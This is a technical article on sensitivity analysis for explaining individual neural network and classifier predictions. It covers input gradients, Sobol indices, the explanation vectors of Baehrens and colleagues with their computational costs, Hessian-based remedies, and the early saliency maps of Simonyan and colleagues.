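# Sensitivity analysis for explaining neural network predictions, and what it costs to compute

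## What a local gradient says about a prediction

Sensitivity analysis explains a single prediction of a neural network. It scores each input feature by the gradient of the network's output, so the features whose small changes would move the output most get the highest scores. A feature is one number in the input, such as a pixel's colour value or the count of a chemical substructure. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists the method in *Annexe 3*, its table of explanation tools. It classes the method as local, because it concerns one case, and post-hoc, because it starts from an already trained model.

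### From features to an output

A trained model is a function $f$ that takes features as input and outputs one or more numbers. In a neural network, this function is made up of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common activation function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A forward pass is one evaluation of the network from input to output.

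A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Explaining a classification first requires choosing one output, which can be the logit or the probability of the class in question. The two can behave quite differently.

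A network with two features and two hidden units is small enough to compute by hand. Let the hidden units be $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 3x_2 - 4)$, and let the output be $f = 2h_1 + 5h_2$. At the input $x = (2, 1)$, the sum in the first hidden unit is 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The sum in the second is −3, which ReLU sets to zero, so the output is 6.

### The input gradient

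The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a very small amount and every other feature stays where it is. The input gradient collects these derivatives for one chosen output, at one input:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

The chain rule gives the gradient exactly. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), which presents a package for the statistics language R, writes out the two slopes that the rule multiplies. The slope of a unit's sum with respect to an incoming activation is the weight on that connection. The slope of a unit's activation with respect to its sum is the slope of the activation function at the current value, which for ReLU is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. A backward pass, or one run of back-propagation, starts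 at the chosen output and multiplies these slopes layer by layer until it reaches the input, adding the products wherever paths meet.

In the small network at $(2, 1)$, the second hidden unit is off, so every path through it contributes zero to the gradient. The remaining paths contribute $2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$ for $x_1$ and $2 \times 1 \times (-1) = -2$ for $x_2$, so the input gradient is $(4, -2)$.

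With the gradient in hand, one can estimate the output at nearby inputs without running the network again. For a small change $e$ to the features,

$$f(x + e) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot e$$

where the dot stands for multiplying each feature's derivative by that feature's change and adding up. This is the first-order approximation: it replaces the function near $x$ with a flat surface of the same slope. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 should raise the output by 0.4, and a fresh forward pass does give 6.4. But raise $x_2$ from 1 to 3 and the approximation fails badly. It predicts a fall from 6 to 2. In fact the second hidden unit switches on along the way and the output climbs to 17.

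The gradient shows only which small changes to this input would move this output most. Among all steps of the same small length, the step along the gradient raises the output fastest. But length depends on the units of the input variables, and a derivative per dollar of income is a thousand times smaller than one per thousand dollars. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise users to normalise the input variables before comparing them.

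Sensitivity scores don't measure how much each feature contributed to the output, though people often read them that way. In the linear model $f = 4x_1 - 2x_2$, the derivative for $x_1$ is 4 everywhere, including at $x_1 = 0$, where the feature adds nothing to the result. In *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Schönhof, Werner and colleagues (2021) applied sensitivity analysis to networks that assess three-dimensional designs of machine parts. They warn that a heatmap of gradients marks the places where changes would make an object more or less like the target class, but doesn't show what makes the object belong to that class.

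In *Neural Nets Tell Why*, from the early 1990s, Casimir Klimasauskas illustrates the idea with an invented example of a refused loan. A network gives an applicant a score of 0.3, and any score below 0.5 means refusal. With 10% more income the score rises to 0.60, and with 10% less it falls to 0.15. Cutting expenses by 10% raises it to 0.40, while owning a home instead of renting raises it only to 0.31. Klimasauskas concludes that low income is the main reason for the refusal, because income is the input that would have to change least to reverse the decision.

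The same figures show how quickly a linear estimate becomes inaccurate. The average slope for income is 0.0225 per percentage point, so a linear estimate for the 10% rise is 0.525, well short of 0.60. Klimasauskas also stressed that the result holds only for the current inputs, and that for another applicant, renting or owning might matter most. When he trained a small network and mapped its sensitivities, they were large near the borders where the output switched between 0 and 1, and small elsewhere. Softmax probabilities behave in much the same way. The slope of a class probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of one half and about 0.001 at 0.999. A near-zero gradient can therefore mean that a feature is irrelevant, or that the probability is already so close to 0 or 1 that no small change matters. Klimasauskas's remedy was to enlarge the change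 until the output responded, but this no longer measures a local slope.

### Three practices with the same name

Outside machine learning, "sensitivity analysis" usually means something broader. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, describe it as the study of how a model's inputs influence its output, with uses from hydrology to nuclear safety and finance. They propose treating all of interpretable machine learning as a branch of it. That is a reasonable way to show what the methods have in common, but a poor guide to how much computation they need, because at least three procedures are called sensitivity analysis and their requirements differ greatly.

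The local gradient at one input is the procedure described so far.

Engineers often vary a model's inputs one at a time. They start from a base case, change one input, rerun the model, record the output and restore the input. Tiny changes give a finite difference, which estimates the derivative from model outputs at slightly different inputs. Larger changes can cover an input's realistic range. Klimasauskas's procedure also changes one input at a time, nudging each up and then down, so it takes two runs per input. The Morris method, a standard screening tool, follows several paths through the input space and changes one input at each step. Scholbeck and colleagues say it needs little computation by the standards of their field, but they also report the common complaint that one-at-a-time designs leave important regions unexplored.

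Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, uses the term "sensitivity analysis" for both gradient maps and the occlusion experiments of Zeiler and Fergus. They slid a small grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the score of the correct class dropped at each position, which takes hundreds of runs of the network for one picture.

Variance-based analysis is global: it starts from a range or a probability distribution for every input, with no particular case in view. All the inputs vary together, and the analyst splits the resulting variance of the output into shares that belong to single inputs or to combinations of them. Each share is a Sobol index. For input $i$ acting alone, when the inputs are independent, it is

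$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

In words, fix $x_i$, average the output over everything else, and see how much that average moves as $x_i$ runs over its range.

Sobol indices and gradients can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. For example, the gradient of $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ is $(1, 2)$ everywhere, which ranks $x_2$ first. But if $x_1$ varies uniformly over an interval ten units wide and $x_2$ over an interval one unit wide, the Sobol index of $x_1$ is $100/104$, or about 96%, and that of $x_2$ is about 4%. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient compares the effects of equal small steps from one point, while the Sobol index also accounts for how much each input varies.

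One-at-a-time analysis needs at least one extra model run per input, and variance-based analysis needs many runs because a Sobol index requires averages over many settings of all the other inputs. When a model is slow, analysts therefore often build a faster approximation, called an emulator, and analyse that. *NNVA* (2019) uses a neural network to emulate a simulation of yeast cells with 35 input parameters, and computes the sensitivities by back-propagation through the network. Global analysis may be infeasible when the slow model is itself a large neural network. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) computed Sobol indices for a tiny network that works on clinical diabetes data, and could then drop some of its inputs without much loss of accuracy. They considered the approach inapplicable to VGG-16 and ResNet-18, two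 well-known image classifiers, and used local analysis for those.

### Partial derivatives before 2010

Schönhof and colleagues trace the idea of the local gradient to the 1960s, when researchers first studied how disturbances to the weights and inputs of self-learning machines led to misclassification. By the early 1990s, researchers had published a small number of papers in which they computed derivatives of trained networks, mostly to find out which inputs a network could do without.

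Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, attached a good specimen to a project report: a conference paper that he had written with Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete. They define sensitivity as the derivative of an output with respect to an input, and for a network with one hidden layer they write the full table of derivatives as a product of four matrices:

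$$S = O' \times W \times Y' \times V$$

$V$ and $W$ hold the weights of the hidden and output layers, and $Y'$ and $O'$ hold the slopes of the activation functions. The weights stay fixed after training, but the slopes depend on the input, so each training example has its own table, which in effect explains every output for that example. Zurada and his co-authors used only the average of these tables over the training set. They ranked the inputs by it, looked for a large gap in the ranking, and deleted the inputs below it.

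In the first test, two outputs depended on three of four inputs and the fourth was irrelevant. The average sensitivities over 81 examples identified the fourth input as the one to remove, and a network without it reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. When the researchers removed one of the other inputs instead, the new network could not learn the data.

Most of the work from those years took the same approach. Steppe's 1994 dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed the measures then in use. In one example, Guo and Uhrig averaged the absolute derivatives of a network that modelled a nuclear power plant to find which variables most affected the plant's heat rate. Pizarroso and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek as an early source for the partial derivatives method. Ecologists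 adopted the method, and *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks* describes their usual procedure, which is to square the derivative for a variable in every record and add up the squares.

Ranking features by their mean squared derivative can hide which ones matter in a single record. Suppose that one feature has a derivative of 10 in one record out of a thousand and zero in the rest, while another has a derivative of 1 throughout. Their mean squares are 0.1 and 1, so the second feature ranks higher, yet in that one record the output is ten times as sensitive to the first. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) warns that such averages can mislead users for this reason. Zurada and his co-authors had already recognized the problem and offered the maximum over all examples as an alternative, though a few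 noisy examples could then make an unimportant input look essential.

Klimasauskas was an exception in trying to explain an individual case, that of a refused applicant. Using the gradient to explain a single prediction became a research subject of its own later, when Baehrens and colleagues studied it for classifiers of any kind in 2010 and Simonyan and colleagues studied it for image networks in 2013.

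### Fast and slow

Sources seem to disagree about how much computation the method takes. Zurada and his co-authors claimed it had a "relatively low computational cost". Pizarroso and colleagues call the operations "time-consuming" and add that the time grows with the size of the network and the data set. Bau presents gradients as a solution to slowness, since a single backward pass covers the whole image. The ICO's table lists a heavy computational burden for two other explanation methods but mentions none for sensitivity analysis.

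Much of the disagreement comes from what each writer compares gradients with. Pizarroso and colleagues compared computing derivatives over a whole data set with the methods of Garson and Olden, which are faster than almost anything else because they only combine the network's weights and use no data. Bau compared computing one gradient with running the network on hundreds of occluded copies of one picture.

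The largest computations come from attempts to cover the input space. Steppe notes that systematically sampling $R$ values for each of $M$ features takes on the order of $R^M$ derivatives, which is $10^{20}$ for ten values and twenty features. A less demanding scheme by Dennis Ruck varies one feature at a time around each training example. With 500 examples and four outputs, it still takes 400,000 derivative evaluations to score a single feature.

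The amount of compute the method needs therefore depends on what one calculates and how often. A bank needs one gradient to find which figures in a refused application the score was most sensitive to, and a million gradients to rank its inputs over a million applications by the same method.

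## Explaining any classifier: the method of Baehrens and colleagues

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) set out to explain single decisions of any classifier, including classifiers that have no gradient. Most tools of the time ranked features over a whole data set, and decision trees were the only classifiers Baehrens and colleagues knew of that explained individual cases. Their explanation vector is the gradient of a class probability at the point to be explained, with one entry per feature. They differentiate the probability directly when the classifier outputs one, and when it outputs only a label, they first build an imitation of the classifier that has a gradient.

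Baehrens and colleagues used nearest neighbours, support vector machines and Gaussian processes in their experiments, but no neural networks. All three methods keep training examples and compare each new case with them. Those comparisons account for most of the computation needed to produce an explanation.

### From an ideal classifier to a real one

The first definition concerns a classifier that nobody has. Suppose that every case $x$ has a true probability of belonging to each class. The Bayes classifier knows these probabilities and picks the class that is least likely to be wrong:

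$$g^*(x) = \arg\min_{c} P(Y \neq c \mid X = x)$$

The explanation vector of a case $x_0$ is the gradient of the probability that this choice is wrong:

$$\zeta(x_0) = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial x} P\big(Y \neq g^*(x_0) \mid X = x\big)\right|_{x = x_0}$$

The class stays fixed at $g^*(x_0)$ while $x$ varies. A positive entry means increasing the feature makes the chosen class less likely, so the vector points away from the current decision.

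A real classifier with two classes often supplies its own estimate $p(x)$ of the probability of the positive class. The second definition simply takes the gradient of that estimate:

$$\eta_p(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x = x_0}$$

A positive entry of $\eta_p$ means that increasing the feature raises the probability of the positive class, whichever class the model predicts. Suppose a model classifies a molecule as toxic with probability 0.8, and the entry of $\eta_p$ for some substructure is +0.1, so more of that substructure would raise the predicted probability of toxicity. Under the first definition the entry is −0.1, because $\zeta$ measures the change in the probability that "toxic" is wrong. For a molecule that the model classifies as harmless, the two definitions give the same sign.

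In a toy example, Baehrens and colleagues trained a model on points in a square, where the positive class fills a triangle with two sides parallel to the axes. The explanation vectors point almost entirely along one feature near either of those sides, but combine both features near the sloping side. A ranking over the whole data set would correctly give the two features equal importance, but would be of little use for explaining a single point near a side parallel to an axis.

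### Imitating a classifier that returns only labels

The k-nearest-neighbour method gives a case the most common label among the $k$ training examples closest to it. Its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the borders between classes, so its gradient is either zero or undefined.

A support vector machine (SVM) computes a continuous score before assigning a label, but the slope of that score can point in the wrong direction. With the usual kernel, the score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training examples, so it fades towards zero far from the data. On the side of the positive cluster facing away from the negative class, the score therefore falls as a point moves further out, even though the point is no more likely to be negative.

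The third definition avoids both problems by replacing the classifier $g$ with a Parzen window classifier, which turns labelled points into smooth probabilities. One runs $g$ on the training points and records the labels it assigns. These can differ from the true labels, since the aim is to reproduce the classifier's mistakes as well. Then one centres a Gaussian bump $k_\sigma(u) = \exp(-\lVert u \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ on each point and estimates the probability of a class at $x$ as its share of the total bump height there:

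$$\hat p_\sigma(y = c \mid x) = \frac{B_c(x)}{\sum_{c'} B_{c'}(x)}$$

where $B_c(x)$ is the combined height at $x$ of the bumps on all points that $g$ labelled $c$. This function has a gradient everywhere, and the explanation vector for a case $z$ is

$$\hat\zeta(z) = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\, \hat p\big(y \neq g(z) \mid x\big)\right|_{x = z}$$

Written out, the derivative is an unwieldy fraction with several sums over the training set. It simplifies a good deal. Let $q$ be the share of bump height at $z$ that comes from points with the same label as $z$. Let $m_{\text{same}}$ be the average of those points, each weighted by its bump height at $z$, and let $m_{\text{other}}$ be the same kind of average for all the remaining points. Then

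$$\hat\zeta(z) = \frac{q(1-q)}{\sigma^2}\,\big(m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{same}}\big)$$

So the vector points from the local average of the case's own class to the local average of the others. It is longest where the classes are evenly mixed and shrinks toward zero deep inside one class. The original classifier $g$ enters the simplified formula only through its labels. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that two classifiers which agree on every label therefore receive exactly the same explanations, however differently they work inside.

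The only setting is the kernel width $\sigma$, which determines how far each bump spreads. The basic rule is to choose the width at which the imitation $\hat g_\sigma$ disagrees with the original on the fewest of $m$ test points $z_j$:

$$\hat\sigma = \arg\min_\sigma \sum_{j=1}^{m} I\{g(z_j) \neq \hat g_\sigma(z_j)\}$$

where $I$ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. But the width that copies the labels best doesn't always give the most useful explanations. For an SVM trained on two-dimensional toy data, a search for the best fit to its labels gave a width of 0.00069. The resulting vectors were sensible at the class borders and zero everywhere else. A width of 0.1 gave useful vectors inside the regions too, pointing to the other class. At 1.0 only two directions were left, and some of the vectors pointed the wrong way. Baehrens and colleagues recommend a wider window than the best fit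 when the inner regions matter, which leaves the choice partly to the user's judgement.

### Flowers and digits

The first experiment used the Iris data, 150 flowers of three species described by the length and width of their petals and sepals. Baehrens and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier with $k = 4$ on 100 flowers to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species. It misclassified 8% of the remaining 50. The best imitation had a width of 0.26 and an error of 3%.

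The explanation vectors showed that the petals were the most important parts for both of the other species, but for opposite reasons. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor*, and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. Averaging the signed gradients over both species would at least partly cancel these effects and could make petal size look unimportant.

In the second experiment, an SVM learned to distinguish handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 × 16 pixels, which gave 256 features. It was trained on 100 images and misclassified 5% of 100 test images. The imitation's predictions differed from the SVM's on only 2% of the test images. To see what the vectors meant, Baehrens and colleagues changed each image in equal steps along its explanation vector. Many twos turned into eights as the missing strokes appeared. One "two" was really a dash included in the data by mistake, and its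 vector showed which strokes to add and which to remove. The eights often failed to become twos, probably because some of them lay in the middle of the cluster of eights. The vectors were less pronounced on test images.

These conclusions all rest on looking at pictures. The imitation's agreement with the SVM is weaker evidence than it seems, because two classifiers can agree on the labels of 98% of the points and still have quite different slopes at those points.

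*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) reports a harder test. It introduced LIME, a rival method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input. The researchers trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. They therefore knew which words mattered and could count how many each method found. LIME found more than 90% on average for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews. The Parzen imitation found far fewer, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many features.

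The imitation did better when simulated users had to recognise predictions that depended on untrustworthy words. It scored 82 to 94 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 92 to 97 for LIME and about 15 for random explanations. But when the simulated users had to choose the better of two classifiers, it was only slightly more useful than chance.

These results are stronger evidence against the imitation than against the gradient. One of the two classifiers in the word-finding test was a logistic regression, whose exact gradient is proportional to its weights and takes almost no computation, but the test used the imitation's gradient instead. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that LIME's own coefficients are proportional to the gradient when the function to be explained is linear.

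### The gradient of a Gaussian process

For their main experiment, Baehrens and colleagues chose a model that outputs a probability and needs no imitation. A Gaussian process classifier predicts from the similarity between a new case and each training example. The kernel measures this similarity, for example with

$$k(x, x') = \exp\big(-w \lVert x - x' \rVert^2\big)$$

which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a new case $x_0$ the model computes two numbers. The first is a mean score, in which each of the $n$ training examples has a learned weight $\alpha_i$:

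$$\bar f(x_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x_0, x_i)$$

The second is a variance, which expresses how uncertain the score is:

$$v(x_0) = k(x_0, x_0) - k_*^{\top} (K + \Sigma)^{-1} k_*$$

Here $k_*$ lists the similarities between $x_0$ and the training examples, $K$ is the $n \times n$ table of similarities among the training examples, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of variance terms. The exact calculation is impossible for classification, so these quantities come from a standard approximation called expectation propagation.

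The model divides the mean by a measure of the uncertainty and converts the result into a probability:

$$p(x_0) = \Phi(s), \qquad s = \frac{\bar f(x_0)}{\sqrt{1 + v(x_0)}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The gradient then follows from the chain rule. The slope of $\Phi$ at $s$ is the height of the normal bell curve, and $s$ depends on $x_0$ through both the mean and the variance, so

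$$\nabla p = \frac{e^{-s^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \left( \frac{\nabla \bar f}{\sqrt{1+v}} - \frac{\bar f}{2(1+v)^{3/2}} \nabla v \right)$$

Two derivatives remain. For feature $j$, the derivative of the mean is

$$\frac{\partial \bar f}{\partial x_{0,j}} = -2w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x_0, x_i)\,(x_{0,j} - x_{i,j})$$

In the variance, the term $k(x_0, x_0)$ is always 1 with this kernel and drops out, which leaves

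$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_{0,j}} = -2\, k_*^{\top} (K + \Sigma)^{-1} \frac{\partial k_*}{\partial x_{0,j}}$$

As with softmax, the gradient shrinks for confident predictions, because the factor in front falls from about 0.40 at $s = 0$ to 0.004 at $s = 3$.

Near the edge of the training data, the gradient can mislead. Far from all examples, the model's prediction returns to 0.5 because there are no nearby examples to inform it. If a case near the edge has a predicted probability of 0.2, moving it away from all the data raises the probability towards 0.5, so the explanation vector can point into empty space, away from the positive examples. Baehrens and colleagues observed this in the triangle example and considered it harmless because the vectors there were too short to see. That holds as long as the display preserves the vectors' lengths, but many displays rescale each vector.

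### Which molecules cause mutations

The main experiment tested whether explanation vectors could recover known chemistry. Drugs should not cause mutations in DNA, and the Ames test is a standard laboratory procedure for checking whether a compound causes them. Baehrens and colleagues had Ames test results for 6,512 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 of the compounds and tested it on the other 4,512. Its AUC was 0.84, meaning it would score a random mutagenic compound higher than a random non-mutagenic one 84% of the time.

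They computed an explanation vector for every test compound and ranked the 142 substructures by their average gradient. Chemists already knew ten of these as toxicophores, which tend to make a compound mutagenic, and five as detoxicophores, which counteract them. They did not give the model this information. Nine of the ten toxicophores ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st, and very few compounds in the data contained it. The five detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138, close to the lowest possible mean of 140. They confirmed the results on ten further random splits of the data.

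This is much better evidence than the pictures of digits, because the answer was known in advance and came from outside the model. But it relies on averaging over thousands of compounds, and Zurada and others had already used averaging in the 1990s. A good average ranking doesn't establish that each individual explanation is right.

Steroids, a family of compounds with a common backbone of four rings, show why local explanations are useful. Epoxides are toxicophores, and almost all non-steroids that contained one had a positive gradient for it. In steroids the gradient was almost always just below zero. Steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides, as toxicologists reported in 1983. A single ranking for all compounds would have hidden this exception. The gradients also suggested that another toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, has a weaker effect in steroids. Baehrens and colleagues had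 not seen this discussed in the pharmaceutical literature. The result was less clear than the one for epoxides, and they did not test it in the laboratory.

Gradients are poorly suited to features that count substructures. A derivative describes only the effect of a very small change in the count, but a molecule can gain only whole epoxide groups. To get the model's prediction for one more group, one has to run the model again with the count raised by one.

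### Counting the operations

Baehrens and colleagues give no running times, but their formulas are explicit enough for anyone to count the arithmetic. The figures below are such a count and do not come from their paper. The unit is a multiply-add, one multiplication followed by one addition. With $n$ training examples and $d$ features, explaining one prediction of the Gaussian process takes three main steps:

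1. The distances from the new case to every training example take $nd$ multiply-adds.
2. Multiplying the stored matrix $(K + \Sigma)^{-1}$ by the list of similarities takes $n^2$.
3. The derivatives of the mean and the variance are both weighted sums of the same differences $x_0 - x_i$, so a single pass over the training data covers them, at another $nd$.

The total is $n^2 + 2nd$ multiply-adds. With 2,000 training compounds and 142 features, that is about 4.6 million for each test compound and about $2 \times 10^{10}$ for all 4,512, which takes seconds on a present-day laptop.

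The prediction itself requires most of this computation, because the model needs the distances and the matrix product to calculate the probability. If the program keeps these results, the explanation adds only the last pass over the data, which takes 284,000 multiply-adds, or about 7% of the computation for the prediction.

Computing the variance is the slow part of each prediction. The mean alone takes time proportional to the number of training points, as *Efficient Exploration of Chemical Kinetics* (2025) notes for Gaussian process models of molecules. Inverting the matrix is a one-off step that takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, the figure *Healing Products of Gaussian Processes* (2021) gives for training. This step is part of building the model, though tuning the kernel's settings repeats it many times.

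With the 142 features of the Ames data, the costs grow like this:

| Training examples | One explanation (multiply-adds) | One-off inversion (order of) | Memory for the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.6 million | 8 × 10⁹ | 32 MB |
| 20,000 | 406 million | 8 × 10¹² | 3.2 GB |
| 200,000 | 40 billion | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 320 GB |

With a hundred times more training data, explaining the prediction for a single molecule takes almost nine thousand times more computation. A trained neural network doesn't store its training examples, so the computation needed to find a gradient by back-propagation depends on the size of the network, not on the amount of training data.

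The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says Gaussian processes were historically limited to about 10,000 training points, but that their reputation for slowness is out of date. Sparse methods replace the $n$ examples with a much smaller number $M$ of representative points, which reduces training to on the order of $nM^2$ operations, according to *Lightweight Gaussian Process Inference in C++ on Metal and CUDA* (2026). With 200 such points instead of the 2,000 compounds, an explanation would take about 100,000 multiply-adds rather than 4.6 million, but it would explain the sparse model's predictions, which can differ from the full model's.

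The Parzen imitation has no matrix to invert or store. An explanation requires computing the distances to all labelled points and then the weighted averages, which takes on the order of $nd$ operations. For the digits, with 100 training images of 256 pixels, that is some tens of thousands of multiply-adds. Setting up the imitation takes more computation. The original classifier has to label every point, and for each candidate width, the imitation's labels must be compared with the original's on a set of test points. The distances for that comparison take $mnd$ multiply-adds for $m$ test points, but can be reused for every width.

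The computation per explanation grows only in proportion to $n$, but a good imitation may need a large $n$. Baehrens and colleagues point out that the original classifier can label any number of artificial points. Each added point requires one more run of that classifier and lengthens the sums in every later explanation. With hundreds or thousands of features, points are so sparse that even a large number may not be enough to estimate the slope well, which is consistent with the poor results on book and DVD reviews.

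Baehrens and colleagues offered the gradient as the practical choice for the time being, above all for classifiers that output probabilities. They hoped to work later on global approaches, such as ones that use the distance from a case to the class borders, but expected these to be "computationally demanding". An earlier method they reviewed, by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, also needs a lot of computation because it compares predictions for every possible subset of the features. With 142 features there are about $5.6 \times 10^{42}$ subsets.

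### When the gradient is zero

When the gradient is zero, the method cannot rank the features. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with three clusters of points in a horizontal row, where the middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to the other. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class peaks, so the gradient is zero even though the horizontal position determines the class.

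Their remedy is to look at the curvature. The explanation vector gives the direction of the small step $\varepsilon$ that most increases the probability that the chosen class $c$ is wrong. A second-order approximation of that increase is

$$P(Y \neq c \mid x_0 + \varepsilon) - P(Y \neq c \mid x_0) \approx \zeta(x_0) \cdot \varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \varepsilon^{\top} H \varepsilon$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the $d \times d$ table of second derivatives. If the first term is zero, the best step of a given length lies along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction of strongest upward curvature. In the example this is the horizontal axis.

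The Hessian can't tell left from right, because $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ give the same value. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) deals with the same ambiguity in a training method for neural networks by trying both directions and keeping the one that changes the output more. For the three clusters, both directions lead out of the class. If the probability is flat all around the point, the second derivatives are zero as well and the remedy yields nothing. Baehrens and colleagues then fall back on wider Parzen windows, which can reach a border that isn't too far away. (For distortions caused by outliers they had another proposal, averaging the gradients in a window around the point.)

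Calculating the full Hessian becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The Hessian for a digit of 256 pixels has 65,536 entries. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and its Hessian has about 23 billion entries, which take up 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Finding all the eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues called this unfeasible for large inputs in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015).

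Miyato and colleagues needed only the top eigenvector of $H$, which power iteration finds without computing the full table. Power iteration starts with a random direction, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The product of $H$ and a direction is approximately the difference between two gradients taken a short step apart, divided by the length of the step, so each round takes about as much computation as one or two gradients. In their experiments, a single round was enough. They were looking for the direction that most changes a network's whole set of class probabilities, but the same procedure works at a peak of one class probability, where the remedy takes a few gradient computations.

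Faster computation would not make the Hessian useful for neural networks with ReLU units. Their logits are linear within each region where the same units stay on, so the Hessian there is zero and has no top eigenvector. In the network with two hidden units from the previous section, both units are off at the input $(0, 1)$, so the output, its gradient and its Hessian are all zero. Yet raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 switches on the second unit and raises the output to 10.

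Switching from the logit to the probability helps only sometimes. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. Inside a linear region, the probability's gradient can be zero only if that difference is constant there (apart from rounding in saturated cases), and then the Hessian is zero too. With three or more classes, the probability of one class can peak inside a linear region because the slopes of the other classes cancel, and the switch helps there.

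Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, examined what curvature adds for ReLU networks. They used the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the class probability and has a gradient along the same line as the probability's. They showed that the Hessian of the loss can be built from the class probabilities and the gradients of the logits, without storing the full matrix. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, computing the Hessian's eigenvectors this way took about 4.2 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

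They also proved that when there are many classes and the network is nearly certain of one, the Hessian's top eigenvector is almost parallel to the gradient. In tests on 1,000 photographs, explanations with and without the curvature term were similar for confident predictions but could differ a good deal for uncertain ones. The Hessian therefore adds little information about direction when such a network is confident. One would most want its help then, because the gradient of a probability tends to be smallest for confident predictions. However, the small gradient already points in nearly the same direction, and rescaling it takes almost no computation.

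## Explaining an image classifier: the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to explain how a neural network classifies photographs. Their saliency map is an image with one sensitivity value per pixel. Where the map is bright, a small change to the photograph would strongly affect the network's score for the chosen class.

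All three belonged to Oxford's Visual Geometry Group (VGG), which competed in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), describes 2012 as the turning point, when a large convolutional network from the University of Toronto won easily. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small region, and the final, fully connected layers combine the remaining values into one logit per class.

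Simonyan and colleagues trained a similar network on 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 classes. The correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 82.3% of the validation images.

### From a linear score to a map

Their derivation starts with a model whose weights anyone can read. Suppose the logit of class $c$ were a linear function of the image $I$, written as one long list of pixel values:

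$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$$

Simonyan and colleagues measure a pixel's importance for the class by the size of its weight. Importance here means how sensitive the class score is to the pixel, rather than how much the pixel contributes to the score.

The logit of a deep network is far from linear. Near a particular image $I_0$, they therefore replace it with its first-order Taylor expansion, the flat approximation that the first section applied to the small network:

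$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The constant $b$ collects everything that doesn't depend on $I$. The weights $w$ now apply to one photograph only, because another photograph activates different units and has a different gradient. One backward pass from the logit to the pixels computes all the weights.

To turn $w$ into a map, they put the derivatives back in the shape of the image and drop the signs. A pixel in a grey image has one derivative, and its absolute value is the score. A pixel in a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, and the map keeps the largest magnitude:

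$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column and $k$ is the colour channel. If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01, the pixel's score is 0.05. The map no longer shows that the score came from the green channel, or that more green would lower the logit. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, this step reduces 150,528 derivatives to 50,176 scores.

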